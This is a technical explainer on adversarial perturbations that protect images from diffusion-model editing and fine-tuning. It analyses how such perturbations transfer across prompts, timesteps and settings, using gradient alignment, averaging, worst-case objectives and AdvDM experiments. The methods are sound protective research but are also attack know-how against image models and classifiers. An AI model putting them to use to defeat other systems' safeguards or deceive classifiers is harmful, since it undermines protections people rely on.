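# How adversarial perturbations against diffusion models carry over to other prompts, timesteps and conditions

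## Diffusion models, their settings and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed from a model, that makes a machine-learning model fail on the image. The change stays within a fixed limit, usually small enough that people do not notice it. Researchers first studied perturbations as attacks on image classifiers. Diffusion models are image generators, and Stable Diffusion is the best-known open example. People use perturbations against these models mainly to protect images. A photographer or painter alters a picture before posting it so that strangers who try to edit it or copy its style get poor results.

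Computing a perturbation usually requires running the model, which takes an image along with a prompt, a noise level, a random seed and sometimes a mask. The inputs other than the image make up the setting of the run. Someone who downloads the perturbed image will choose a different setting, so the perturbation is of little use unless its effect carries over. How much of the effect carries over depends partly on where the model combines the image with the setting.

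### How a latent diffusion model works

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real images and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, a little at a time. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images.

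Running diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder E turns the image x into a smaller array of numbers, the latent code z₀ = E(x), and a decoder turns a latent code back into an image in a single pass. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder first, separately from the diffusion model, and can then reuse them for many diffusion models. Stable Diffusion up to version 2.1 has this design.

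The noising step has a closed form. At timestep t the noisy latent code is

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps. On their schedule the weight √ᾱₜ on the clean image is about 0.95 at timestep 100, about 0.28 at timestep 500 and less than 0.01 at the end. Since the formula leads from z₀ to any zₜ in one jump, someone who computes a perturbation can pick a timestep at random and test its effect there without going through all the earlier ones.

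The network, written ε̂, sees the noisy code, the timestep and a condition c such as a prompt. Its training loss is the mean squared error of its guess about the noise:

mean over images, t and ε of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

with every timestep equally likely. The exact likelihood bound would put more weight on the lowest noise levels. Ho and colleagues dropped that weighting because the images came out better without it.

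Generation reverses the noising process. The sampler, the procedure that turns predictions into an image, draws a random z at the highest timestep. It then uses the network to predict the noise in z, subtracts a scaled share of that noise, adds a little fresh noise and repeats. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) explains that another sampler, DDIM, can skip steps, which saves time but somewhat reduces quality. The random seed determines all the noise drawn in a run, so two users with the same image and prompt can get different pictures if their seeds differ.

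The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the words into a list of vectors, from which the network computes keys K and values V. Each location in the network's internal representation of the image supplies a query Q, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The layer thus compares each location with every word and gives it a mixture of the words' values, weighted towards the best matches. This happens at every denoising step but not in the encoder E, which processes the image the same way for every prompt.

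A second mechanism, guidance, controls how strongly the prompt counts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with and without conditions, by replacing the condition with an empty one, ∅, in a random share of the training examples. At generation time the network makes two predictions, and the sampler moves from the unconditional one towards the conditional one and past it:

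ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + g · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

At g = 1, this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values make outputs follow the prompt more closely but vary less, a trade-off that *Generative Models* (2026) also describes. Guidance is part of the setting because g multiplies the difference the prompt makes, and a user can change g with a slider.

### Editing and fine-tuning

A protected picture can meet a diffusion model in two ways, and the difference decides what a perturbation has to achieve.

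In editing, the model's weights stay frozen and the picture is an input. In the simplest kind, image variation, a technique called SDEdit adds noise to the picture up to some intermediate timestep and then denoises it under a new prompt. The user chooses how much noise to add; more noise leaves less of the original. In inpainting, the user also supplies a mask, and the model redraws only the part the mask leaves open. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, give the example of two men watching tennis. The mask keeps their heads, the prompt asks for a wedding, and the model paints a wedding around them.

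In instruction-guided editing, the user writes what to change and doesn't need to supply a mask or describe the finished picture. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, built such an editor by training a version of Stable Diffusion on more than 450,000 machine-generated examples, each consisting of an image, an instruction and a result. SDEdit uses the input picture only as a noisy starting point, whereas InstructPix2Pix feeds the picture's clean latent code into the network at every denoising step, alongside the noisy one. It also uses two guidance strengths, one for the instruction and one for the picture. Lowering the second lets the output stray further from the original picture and presumably weakens the effect of any perturbation in it.

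In fine-tuning, the model learns from the picture. Textual inversion leaves the network's weights unchanged and searches for a single new word vector that makes the model reproduce a subject or a style. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu et al., 2023) tested textual inversion on groups of five images. For each group, 5,000 optimisation steps found a new "word", from which the model then generated 50 pictures. DreamBooth adjusts the network's weights. With either method, the protected picture need not be present when the model generates, so a perturbation has to spoil what the model learns, and the damage has to persist in every prompt where the user later puts the new word.

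### Computing a perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the general problem for classifiers as choosing a set of allowed perturbations and then finding the one that raises the model's loss most. For images, the usual set contains every perturbation δ that changes each colour value of each pixel by at most η. (Most papers write ε for this limit, the same letter as for the noise.) Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the limit of 8/255 that Liang and colleagues used allows a shift of eight levels. Salman and colleagues allowed twice that, 16/255. A larger limit should allow more damage, so results at different limits are not directly comparable.

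Let L(x + δ, s) stand for the harm that a perturbed image does to the model in setting s. L may be the noise-prediction loss, or it may measure how close the edited image comes to a plain grey square. The standard way to make L large is projected gradient ascent, which most papers call projected gradient descent, or PGD, after the version that makes a loss small. It repeats one update:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, s)), −η, η )

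The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a tiny change to each colour value would raise L. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same small step α. Clipping pulls back any value that leaves the allowed range. Salman and colleagues took 200 steps of 2/255, and Liang and colleagues took 40 steps of 1/255. In both cases, a value that moves the same way every time reaches its limit after eight steps, and later steps mainly change which values are raised and which are lowered.

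Mądry and colleagues restarted the optimisation from many random points on classifiers of small images. The runs ended at very similar losses, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. If diffusion models behave the same way, many perturbations work about equally well in a single setting, and nothing in the optimisation favours those that also work in other settings.

### Why the protector has to commit first

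Salman and colleagues introduced the term immunisation for perturbing one's own image before release so that later AI edits fail. The idea has since spread beyond photo editing. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools for artists who fear imitation, such as the well-known Glaze and Nightshade, and for people who want to stop strangers from fine-tuning a model on their face or using their portraits in face-swapping or video-animation software. Traditional security terms fit badly here because the person who computes the "attack" is the one who needs protection. Zhang and colleagues call that person the protector and the unwanted user the adversary.

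The protector has to perturb a picture before releasing it and cannot change the perturbation in copies that are already circulating. The adversary chooses the prompt, mask, seed and sampler afterwards, and can try again when an edit fails. Zhang and colleagues call this a "first-mover disadvantage".

The protector often does not know the model either, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope the real one behaves similarly. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) assume an owner who cannot tell which commercial editor an adversary will use. They found that earlier immunisation methods had little effect on GPT-Image, Google's Nano Banana and Grok Imagine. Salman and colleagues had already warned that no perturbation would carry over perfectly to future models. They proposed that developers train new models to react to the old perturbations, and that policy encourage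 or compel them to do so.

A change of model and a change of setting are separate problems, though the literature often uses "transfer" for both. Zhang and colleagues reserve "transferability" for a change of model, and do not count a new mask, prompt or seed as such a change. Here, a perturbation transfers when it keeps its effect in a setting that was not used to compute it. This is easier than transfer between models, because the protector may have the same model that the adversary will run, but a perturbation can still fail to transfer.

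### Measuring the effect

Researchers report the effect with a handful of measures. Some grow when the protection works and others shrink.

| Measure | What it captures | When protection works |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Pixel-by-pixel agreement of two images, in decibels | Lower |
| SSIM | Agreement of two images in local brightness, contrast and structure; 1 means identical | Lower |
| LPIPS | Distance between two images in the features of a pretrained network; 0 means identical | Higher |
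| FID | Distance between two sets of images in their feature statistics | Higher |
| CLIP similarity | Match between the output and the prompt, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text | Lower |
| Face-detection failure rate | Share of generated portraits in which a detector finds no face | Higher |
| Immunisation success rate | Share of attempted edits that fail, by a criterion the researchers choose | Higher |

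In editing experiments, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS usually compare the edit of the protected picture with the edit of the original. The comparison makes sense only if both edits share a seed, since a new seed changes the result anyway. Salman and colleagues looked for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the original and then reused it for the protected picture. Researchers also use the same measures to check that a perturbation is faint. The desired directions are then reversed, so PSNR between the original and the protected picture should be high. A perturbation limit of 8/255 guarantees at least 30 decibels.

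In 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the stronger of Salman and colleagues' two methods lowered PSNR to 13.6 and SSIM to 0.50, and raised FID to 168. Random noise of the same strength, which they judged to leave the edits almost unchanged, gave a PSNR of 19.2, an SSIM of 0.75 and an FID of 83. A perturbation therefore has to beat the figures for random noise, and an FID of 83 alone would not show that it works.

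Two edits can also differ greatly without either one failing. With the weaker method, the wedding prompt still put the two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. This counts as protection under PSNR, but an adversary who wanted the men at a wedding might be satisfied. CLIP similarity helps here because it measures how well the output matches the prompt, but it can stay high even when the men are no longer recognisable, which is what the protector wanted. The evidence is most convincing where several measures agree.

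### One setting or many

The main choice in computing a perturbation is which settings to put into L. A fixed-setting attack picks one setting s₀, for instance a single prompt with a single seed, and solves

maximise L(x + δ, s₀) over all δ within the limit.

An expectation-based attack picks a distribution P over settings and solves

maximise the mean of L(x + δ, s), with s drawn from P, over all δ within the limit.

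The protector cannot compute that mean exactly because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Instead, the protector samples one or a few settings at each step, averages their gradients and updates δ as before. AdvDM, the method of Liang and colleagues, averages over timesteps and noise, while prompt-agnostic perturbations average over prompts. Protecting against fine-tuning takes more computation because the weights or word vectors in L depend on the perturbed image. Some protectors avoid choosing prompts by attacking only the encoder, in which case L does not contain the prompt.

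Either kind of perturbation is then used in settings from a third source, the distribution Q of settings that adversaries actually use. The transfer gap is the mean effect in the settings used for optimisation minus the mean effect in settings from Q. A small gap does not show that a perturbation is effective, since one that has no effect in any setting has a gap of zero. The gap can be negative if Q contains settings that are easy to disrupt. A fair comparison measures the effect of both perturbations on the same Q, under the same perturbation limit.

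If both optimisations reached their true maximum, no other perturbation within the limit would beat the fixed-setting one at s₀, and none would beat the expectation-based one on average over P. Neither guarantee extends to Q when Q differs from P, so comparing the two there takes experiments. For example, a protector who averages over fifty polite descriptions of a portrait has no guarantee that the perturbation will work against prompts for undressing the sitter.

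The expectation-based form comes from work on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed the problem that perturbations against image classifiers tended to stop working when the camera moved or the light changed. Their paper, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which maximises the average log-probability of a chosen wrong label over random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and brightness, and noise, all drawn anew at every gradient step. Averaged over 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of new random transformations. These came from the same distribution as the ones used in the optimisation, so P and Q were equal.

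In the next experiment, with two 3D-printed objects, P and Q differed. The optimisation used simulated views with a rough model of camera noise and printing errors (P), while the test used 100 real photographs of each object (Q). The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. An approximate P can evidently be good enough, though the success rate varied a lot between the two objects. A diffusion model's prompt or timestep takes the same place in the formula as the camera view, although it does not transform the image as a camera does.

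Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider distribution of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. Tolerating rotation, shifts and rescaling together, for example, took a larger perturbation than tolerating rotation alone. If a protector must keep the perturbation within 8/255, covering more settings may therefore weaken its effect in each.

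## Why a perturbation built for one setting may work in another

A perturbation can work in a setting its maker never tried if the pixel changes that harm the model there resemble the changes that harm it in the settings used for optimisation. Gradients give a way to measure the resemblance. Let g_s stand for ∇L(x, s), the gradient in setting s. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, s) ≈ L(x, s) + δ · g_s

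so the effect in setting s is roughly the dot product of the perturbation with that setting's gradient. A perturbation at right angles to g_s has no first-order effect there, and one that points against g_s makes the model's job slightly easier.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what follows when someone computes a perturbation on one classifier and uses it on another. The same algebra holds when the model stays the same and the setting changes. Suppose the perturbation may have a Euclidean length of at most η. The best choice for setting s is then η · g_s/‖g_s‖, and its effect in another setting u is

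η · ‖g_u‖ · cos(g_s, g_u).

The largest first-order effect that a perturbation of length η can have in u is η · ‖g_u‖, so the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is the fraction of that maximum that carries over. If the limit is instead that each colour value can change by at most η, the best first-order choice for s is η · sign(g_s). Its first-order effect in u is η times the dot product of sign(g_s) and g_u, so the cosine is only an approximate guide to how much carries over.

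The factor ‖g_u‖ depends on the setting the adversary picks, not on the perturbation. A perturbation may do little in a new setting because the gradients point in different directions, or because that setting is hard for any perturbation to disrupt. A researcher can tell these causes apart by optimising a second perturbation directly for u and comparing its effect in u with that of the first.

In experiments with classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. Their approximation holds for small perturbations or for losses with little curvature. Attacks on diffusion models often take dozens of steps and compute a new gradient at each, so gradient alignment at the original picture can explain only part of the transfer.

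A small cosine between the gradients for two prompts may still matter. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 colour values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.001. A cosine of 0.1 would be about a hundred times larger. Some alignment seems likely in a latent diffusion model because every gradient passes back through the same encoder, which presumably responds to some pixel patterns much more than to others. Two prompts can still push the latent code in opposite directions.

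### An illustration with numbers

In this hypothetical example, the gradient in each setting is the sum of a shared part a and a part r specific to that setting. The specific parts all have the same length and are at right angles to a and to each other. The protector averages the gradients of n settings and uses a perturbation of length 1 in the direction of the average.

Averaging leaves a untouched, while the n separate parts combine to a length of only |r|/√n. In an unseen setting, the effect is

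|a|² / √(|a|² + |r|²/n)

and in each of the n sampled settings it is √(|a|² + |r|²/n). With |a| = 1 and |r| = 3, any two gradients have a cosine of 0.1, and the effects are as follows.

| Settings averaged (n) | Effect in each sampled setting | Effect in an unseen setting | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 36 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
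| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The fixed-setting attack (n = 1) scores 3.16 in its own setting, ten times its effect anywhere else. Averaging over nine settings (n = 9) lowers the effect in the sampled settings by 1.75, which is more than half, and raises the effect in unseen settings by 0.39, which more than doubles it. The transfer gap therefore shrinks by 2.14, mostly because the attack is weaker in the sampled settings.

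Averaging over more settings also has diminishing returns. Three settings are enough to reach half of the maximum effect in unseen settings, but reaching 90% takes 39 and reaching 99% takes 444. Averaging cannot raise the effect above this maximum, which is |a|. If the settings have no shared part, the effect in an unseen setting is zero for every n. A perturbation averaged over nine settings would still have an effect of 1.00 in each of those nine, so a protector who tests only on the sampled settings would not notice the failure.

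The example also assumes that the separate parts are independent, which would not be true of fifty paraphrases of one prompt. Averaging preserves whatever the paraphrases have in common, just as it preserves a, but that common part does not help against a different kind of prompt. If the separate parts in the sample had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each other, the effect on such a prompt would never exceed 0.60, however many paraphrases the protector added.

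*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches similar conclusions for classifiers, with surrogate models in place of settings. It treats transfer as a generalisation problem, like that of a model trained on a finite sample. Its "transferability error" is the gap in expected loss between the perturbation found on N surrogates and the best one within the limit. For a common type of network, the paper's upper bound on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the bound takes four times as many surrogates. The shortfall in the illustration shrinks faster, roughly as 1/n. The bound gets worse when the surrogates depend on one another, which is the paraphrase problem again. In its main form, the bound also assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the surrogates, which for prompts would mean that P equals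 Q.

Yao and colleagues attacked an image classifier with perturbations computed on up to 18 small networks, and the success rate rose as they added networks. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same trend on larger classifiers, but success rates from small ensembles varied widely depending on which networks were in them. By analogy, a perturbation averaged over two or three prompts may work well or badly depending on which prompts happen to be chosen.

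Even in a single setting, the part of the gradient not shared with other settings can be mostly noise. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how small-scale oscillations in a classifier's loss make its gradient noisy, which hurts transfer to other classifiers, and proposes averaging several gradient samples to reduce the noise.

### Gradients that conflict

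The separate parts discussed so far have been at right angles, but gradients can also oppose each other. The clearest measurement comes from a robotics paper, *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026). *DRIFT* attacked π₀, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. π₀ produces each movement in ten denoising steps, much as a diffusion model produces an image. The attack optimised a small patch in the robot's wrist-camera view to disturb the network's predictions. The gradients for the first and last steps were partly opposed, with a cosine of about −0.35.

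A patch optimised for the first step alone broke 99.8% of the tasks that the robot could otherwise solve. A patch optimised for the first three steps together broke 77.5%, and one optimised for the first five broke 79.7%. Tae and Lee attribute the drop to gradients from different steps partly cancelling each other. As evidence, they report that the length of the summed gradient, divided by the sum of the separate gradients' lengths, falls from 1.00 for one step to 0.45 for all ten.

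This explanation is only partly convincing. The made-up gradients in the illustration above never oppose each other and would give a ratio of 0.44 for ten settings, and averaging helps there. The first-step gradient was well aligned with those of the next few steps, yet adding just two of them weakened the patch. The results also varied a lot between random seeds.

For image protection, it matters more that every run goes through all ten steps. An error made at the first step carries over into the later ones, so a patch that works there doesn't need to work at the others. A protector who doesn't know the prompt can't target a single prompt in the same way, because no one prompt is part of every edit.

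The gradients for many prompts also can't all strongly oppose one another. The average cosine between pairs of n gradients is at least −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 prompts. The gradients can still split into two groups that point in opposite directions, and averaging over both groups would then cancel most of what works for either.

### Large gradients and the sign step

Averaging gradients across settings favours the settings with large gradients. Suppose two settings have gradients at right angles, one of length 10 and the other of length 1. A perturbation of length 1 along their average has an effect of 9.95 in the first setting and 0.10 in the second. No other perturbation of that length has a higher mean effect, but this one leaves the second setting almost unprotected. If the protector first rescales the gradients to equal length, the effects are 7.07 and 0.71, each 71%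 of the maximum possible in that setting.

The sign step in projected gradient ascent incidentally corrects for some of the difference in gradient size between settings, because making a gradient ten times as large doesn't change its signs. If each step uses one sampled setting, the picture changes by the same amount whatever the size of that setting's gradient. But if each step averages gradients from several settings before taking the sign, the large ones still dominate wherever the settings disagree.

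Suppose a colour value has gradients of +10, −1 and −1 in three settings. Their average is positive, so averaging them before taking the sign raises the value at every step. If each step instead uses the sign of the gradient from one randomly sampled setting, the value rises a third of the time and falls two thirds of the time, so it drifts downwards. The two procedures can therefore move the same value in opposite directions, although many descriptions treat them as interchangeable estimates of the same expectation. They would be interchangeable in plain gradient ascent, which does not take the sign.

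Both procedures are in use. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2024) describes AdvDM as drawing a timestep and noise at random and taking a sign step on the resulting gradient, so timesteps with large gradients do not automatically dominate the result. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages before taking the sign. It generates several random continuations from an early denoising state, estimates the finished edit from each, and takes the sign of the gradient of the average distance of these estimates from the clean edit. Since the continuations share a prompt and an early state, their gradients may be similar enough in size that the order of averaging and taking the sign matters little. The order would matter more in an average over very different prompts or timesteps.

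Sampling one setting per step makes the gradient noisier. In the illustration with |a| = 1 and |r| = 3, if the shared part is equally strong at every colour value and the separate parts are Gaussian, the sign of a single gradient agrees with the shared part at about 63% of colour values, compared with 84% for an average of nine. Taking many steps can make up for this. At 63% agreement, each step moves a colour value forward by about a quarter of the step size on average, so it needs around 31 steps of 1/255 to reach a limit of 8/255, and Liang and colleagues took 40.

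The little direct evidence also suggests that random sampling weakens an attack only slightly. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), an attack on four classifiers that used their mean loss did slightly better than one that picked a random classifier at each step, provided the optimisation ran long enough.

### The average and the worst case

A protector might care less about the average edit than about the one that succeeds. If an edit fails under 90% of prompts, and attempts are independent, an adversary who tries ten prompts has a 65% chance of at least one success. This is an argument for replacing the average with a worst-case objective,

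maximise the smallest L(x + δ, s) among the sampled settings, over all δ within the limit,

which researchers call max-min, or min-max when they write it as minimising the attacker's loss. For the two gradients of lengths 10 and 1, the three ways of combining them compare as follows.

| Objective | Effect where the gradient is 10 | Effect where the gradient is 1 | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.95 | 0.10 | 5.02 |
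| Average of gradients rescaled to equal length | 7.07 | 0.71 | 3.89 |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The worst-case objective raises the smaller effect tenfold over the plain average and gives up four fifths of the mean.

In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested worst-case attacks on image classifiers. Their algorithm gives each model, image or transformation a weight, then alternates between improving the perturbation under the current weights and shifting weight towards the cases where the attack is weakest. Expectation over transformation, the method of Athalye and colleagues, is the special case in which the weights stay equal.

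Adaptive weights gave large gains when a few targets were much harder to fool than the rest. In a test on four classifiers of handwritten digits, equal weights fooled all four at once on 48% of images, and adaptive weights did so on 90%. Under equal weights, two of the classifiers got almost nothing right, while the other two still labelled 41% and 35% of the images correctly. Adaptive weights reduced these figures to 7% and 6%, but raised the accuracy of the first two classifiers by one or two percentage points.

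The gain was smaller with image transformations. The share of images that fooled a classifier in all six versions (the original, two flips, a crop and two brightness changes) rose from 56–72% to 60–77%, depending on the classifier. The average success rate also rose by about one percentage point.

The trade-off was worse when one perturbation had to work on many images. For one of the classifiers and groups of ten digits, the worst-case objective raised the share of groups in which every image fooled the classifier from 2.1% to only 4.3%. The average success rate on individual images fell from 66% to 44%.

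All these tests used the same models, images and transformations as the optimisation. They show that Wang and colleagues could raise the minimum over a known list, but a protector needs more than that, because an adversary can find a worse prompt than any in a sample of twenty. A single prompt that no perturbation can disrupt would also keep the minimum low, and the optimisation would concentrate on that prompt to no effect. Wang and colleagues limit this concentration with a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. The stronger the penalty, the closer the objective is to an ordinary average rather than the pure worst case.

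"Worst" means the lowest value of L, but the noise-prediction loss has different baselines at different timesteps. A timestep may therefore rank as the worst simply because its loss is always low.

### The transferability bound

The gradient account is an approximation. Chen and colleagues instead adapted a theorem about image classifiers to guarantee a minimum probability that a perturbation transfers. They treat the denoising network at each timestep as a separate surrogate model F, and the full editing process, with its own prompt, mask and guidance strength, as the target G.

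A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient differs between any two images by at most β times the distance between them. When β is small, the gradient at the original image is a good approximation of the gradient at images some distance away. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the loss gradients of F and G on the same image, and S is its lowest value over all images and all draws of the noise.

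A perturbation transfers, in this theorem, if the losses of both models are at or below set thresholds, L₁ for F and L₂ for G, on the original picture and above them on the perturbed one. Let φ be the largest share of images on which the perturbation may fail to push F over its threshold, let γ_F and γ_G be the shares of original pictures already over the thresholds, and let η limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. Then the probability of transfer is at least

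(1 − φ) − (γ_F + γ_G) − [η(1 + φ) − c_F(1 − φ)] / (η − c_G) − [η(1 − φ) / (η − c_G)] · √(2 − 2S)

where

c_F = the minimum over images of (L₁ − L_F(x) − βη²/2) / ‖∇L_F(x)‖

c_G = the maximum over images of (L₂ − L_G(x) + βη²/2) / ‖∇L_G(x)‖.

The first term is the success rate on the surrogate, and the second subtracts pictures that were already over a threshold. A perturbation that succeeds on F must have moved at least a distance c_F along F's gradient, and one that moves more than c_G along G's gradient is certain to succeed on G. The third term penalizes a poor match between c_F and c_G, and the last penalizes misaligned gradients and is zero when S = 1. Less curvature (a smaller β) raises c_F and lowers c_G, and both changes improve the bound. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that a protector should compute perturbations at timesteps where the surrogate is smooth.

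It is worth checking when the bound exceeds zero, since a probability of at least −0.4 is no guarantee. In the most favourable case, with no failures on the surrogate and no original picture over a threshold, the bound simplifies to

[c_F − c_G − η√(2 − 2S)] / (η − c_G).

The distance c_F is below η if the perturbation succeeds on any image, and c_G cannot be negative if any original picture is within the target's threshold. The bound can therefore be positive only if √(2 − 2S) < 1, which means S > 0.5. Since S is the lowest cosine over all images and noise draws, a single badly aligned case is enough to cancel the guarantee. Even with favorable values of η = 1, c_F = 0.9, c_G = 0.2 and a lowest cosine of 0.9, the guaranteed probability is only 32%. If the lowest cosine is 0.7 instead, there is no guarantee.

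The bound is uninformative even when the target is the surrogate itself, with the same threshold. A perturbation that succeeds on the surrogate then succeeds on the target by definition. But c_F is a minimum with the curvature term subtracted, and c_G is a maximum with it added, so c_F can't exceed c_G and the bound is never above zero.

A realistic perturbation might change each colour value by up to 8/255. For a 512 × 512 image with colours on a scale from 0 to 1, its Euclidean length η can then reach 27.8. At that length, the curvature term βη²/2 is 387β, which makes c_F negative and removes the guarantee unless the loss is extremely smooth.

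The theorem thus suggests that perturbations transfer better from smooth, well-aligned surrogates, but it gives no usable probability that they will transfer. Experiments have tested this suggestion only loosely. Measuring curvature in a model as large as Stable Diffusion took more computation than Chen and colleagues had available, so they measured the size of the gradient instead, reasoning that it bounds smoothness. But a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has a large gradient and no curvature. A small surrogate gradient can also improve the bound without more smoothness, because ‖∇L_F(x)‖ divides c_F, though it makes the surrogate harder to push over its threshold. If perturbations from timesteps with small gradients work better, that is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm its explanation.

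Earlier work on classifiers also gives reason for caution. *TRS* (2021) contains the original bound and uses it for defence, to train groups of classifiers among which perturbations transfer poorly. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) refined the bound with a local measure of curvature and studied surrogates trained on perturbed images. Training on slightly perturbed images made a classifier a better surrogate, but training on strongly perturbed ones made it a worse one. As the training perturbations grew, the surrogate became smoother but its gradients became less similar to the target's, and eventually the loss of similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness. A protector who chooses settings only for smoothness could have the same problem, and Chen and colleagues found that both smoothness and gradient similarity vary with the timestep.

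## Averaging over timesteps and noise when the image is edited

The timestep and the noise are the easiest settings to average over because the timesteps are the integers from 1 to 1,000 and the noise comes from a known Gaussian distribution. Prompts are harder because a protector has to guess which ones an adversary will type. Liang and colleagues' AdvDM samples every timestep with equal probability. Later experiments on image editing showed that sampling only from a narrow range of high timesteps can do far more damage.

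### How AdvDM works

AdvDM rests on the idea that a diffusion model cannot make good use of a picture to which it assigns a very low probability. If p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to image x, the protector would like to

minimise p(x + δ) over all δ within the limit.

Nobody can compute this density directly, because it adds up every sequence of noisy images x₁, …, x_T through which the model could arrive at x₀:

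p(x₀) = ∫ p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) dx₁ … dx_T.

Liang and colleagues therefore sample such sequences by adding noise to the perturbed picture, and lower the average joint probability of picture and sequence. They then replace the probability with its negative logarithm, which the protector has to maximise. Finally, they add log q, where q is the probability of drawing that sequence by adding noise to the picture. The extra term doesn't affect the optimisation, since the noise has a fixed variance and the mean of log q is the same for every picture. The objective is now

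mean over sequences of −log [ p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) / q(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) ],

which is the loss that diffusion models minimise in training. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss on real images, whereas AdvDM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it.

The training loss is an upper bound on −log p(x). Training lowers this bound and so limits how large −log p(x) can be, but raising the bound doesn't force −log p(x) to rise. The derivation therefore doesn't prove that the picture becomes less likely, and experiments are needed to find out whether AdvDM spoils a model's output.

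On a latent diffusion model, the loss becomes the noise-prediction error, and one iteration goes as follows:

1. Encode the current picture to get z₀ = E(x + δ).
2. Draw a timestep t uniformly from 1 to 1,000 and a noise sample ε, and mix them with z₀ to get zₜ.
3. Compute the gradient of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t)‖ with respect to the pixels, going back through the denoising network and the encoder.
4. Take a sign step of 1/255 and clip the total change to 8/255.

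The error in step 3 is not squared, unlike in the training loss, but this doesn't change the update because the sign step discards the gradient's length.

Liang and colleagues chose 40 iterations as a compromise. In a test with textual inversion, 1,000 iterations raised the FID from 186 to 212 but increased the time per image from 6 seconds to almost 3 minutes. Repeated sampling helped in that test, as a version without it reached an FID of 164, compared with 55 for unperturbed pictures. For editing, they showed example pictures but no measurements.

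### A narrow range against the full average

Chen and colleagues treat uniform sampling of timesteps as an attack on 1,000 equally weighted surrogate models, one per timestep, and suggest that a protector may do better with a subset. They split the timesteps into ten ranges of 100 and ran AdvDM on each, with the same perturbation limit, step size and number of iterations as before.

Their image-variation test used 100 pictures with five prompts each. The edits used a strength of 0.7, 100 denoising steps and a guidance strength of 7.5. FID here measures the distance between the edits and the original pictures, so it is high even without a perturbation. The results below are for perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested on four models. The "full chain" attack runs several denoising steps and optimises the resulting picture. A GPU with 40 GB of memory could fit at most five steps.

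| Timesteps used | Iterations | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 164.28 | 166.51 | 195.82 | 130.41 |
| All (uniform AdvDM) | 40 | 166.86 | 173.84 | 213.68 | 180.03 |
| All (uniform AdvDM) | 1,000 | 173.77 | 171.11 | 230.73 | 184.93 |
| Full chain | 40 | 182.40 | 178.99 | 228.90 | 162.77 |
| 500 only | 40 | 169.13 | 168.57 | 213.90 | 179.48 |
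| 1,000 only | 40 | 195.62 | 193.11 | 243.57 | 188.71 |
| 800 to 900 | 40 | 202.56 | 200.74 | 251.58 | 188.60 |
| 800 to 900 | 500 | 243.93 | 242.59 | 279.78 | 192.93 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, uniform AdvDM raised the FID by only 2.6 points. Restricting it to timesteps 800 to 900 raised the FID by 38.3 points, more than twice as much as the full-chain attack did. The edits had a lattice-like texture across the whole picture, and a CLIP-based score for how natural they looked fell from 0.45 to 0.30. Their match with the prompt hardly changed, going from 34.47 to 33.52, so an adversary would still get a picture of roughly what the prompt asked for.

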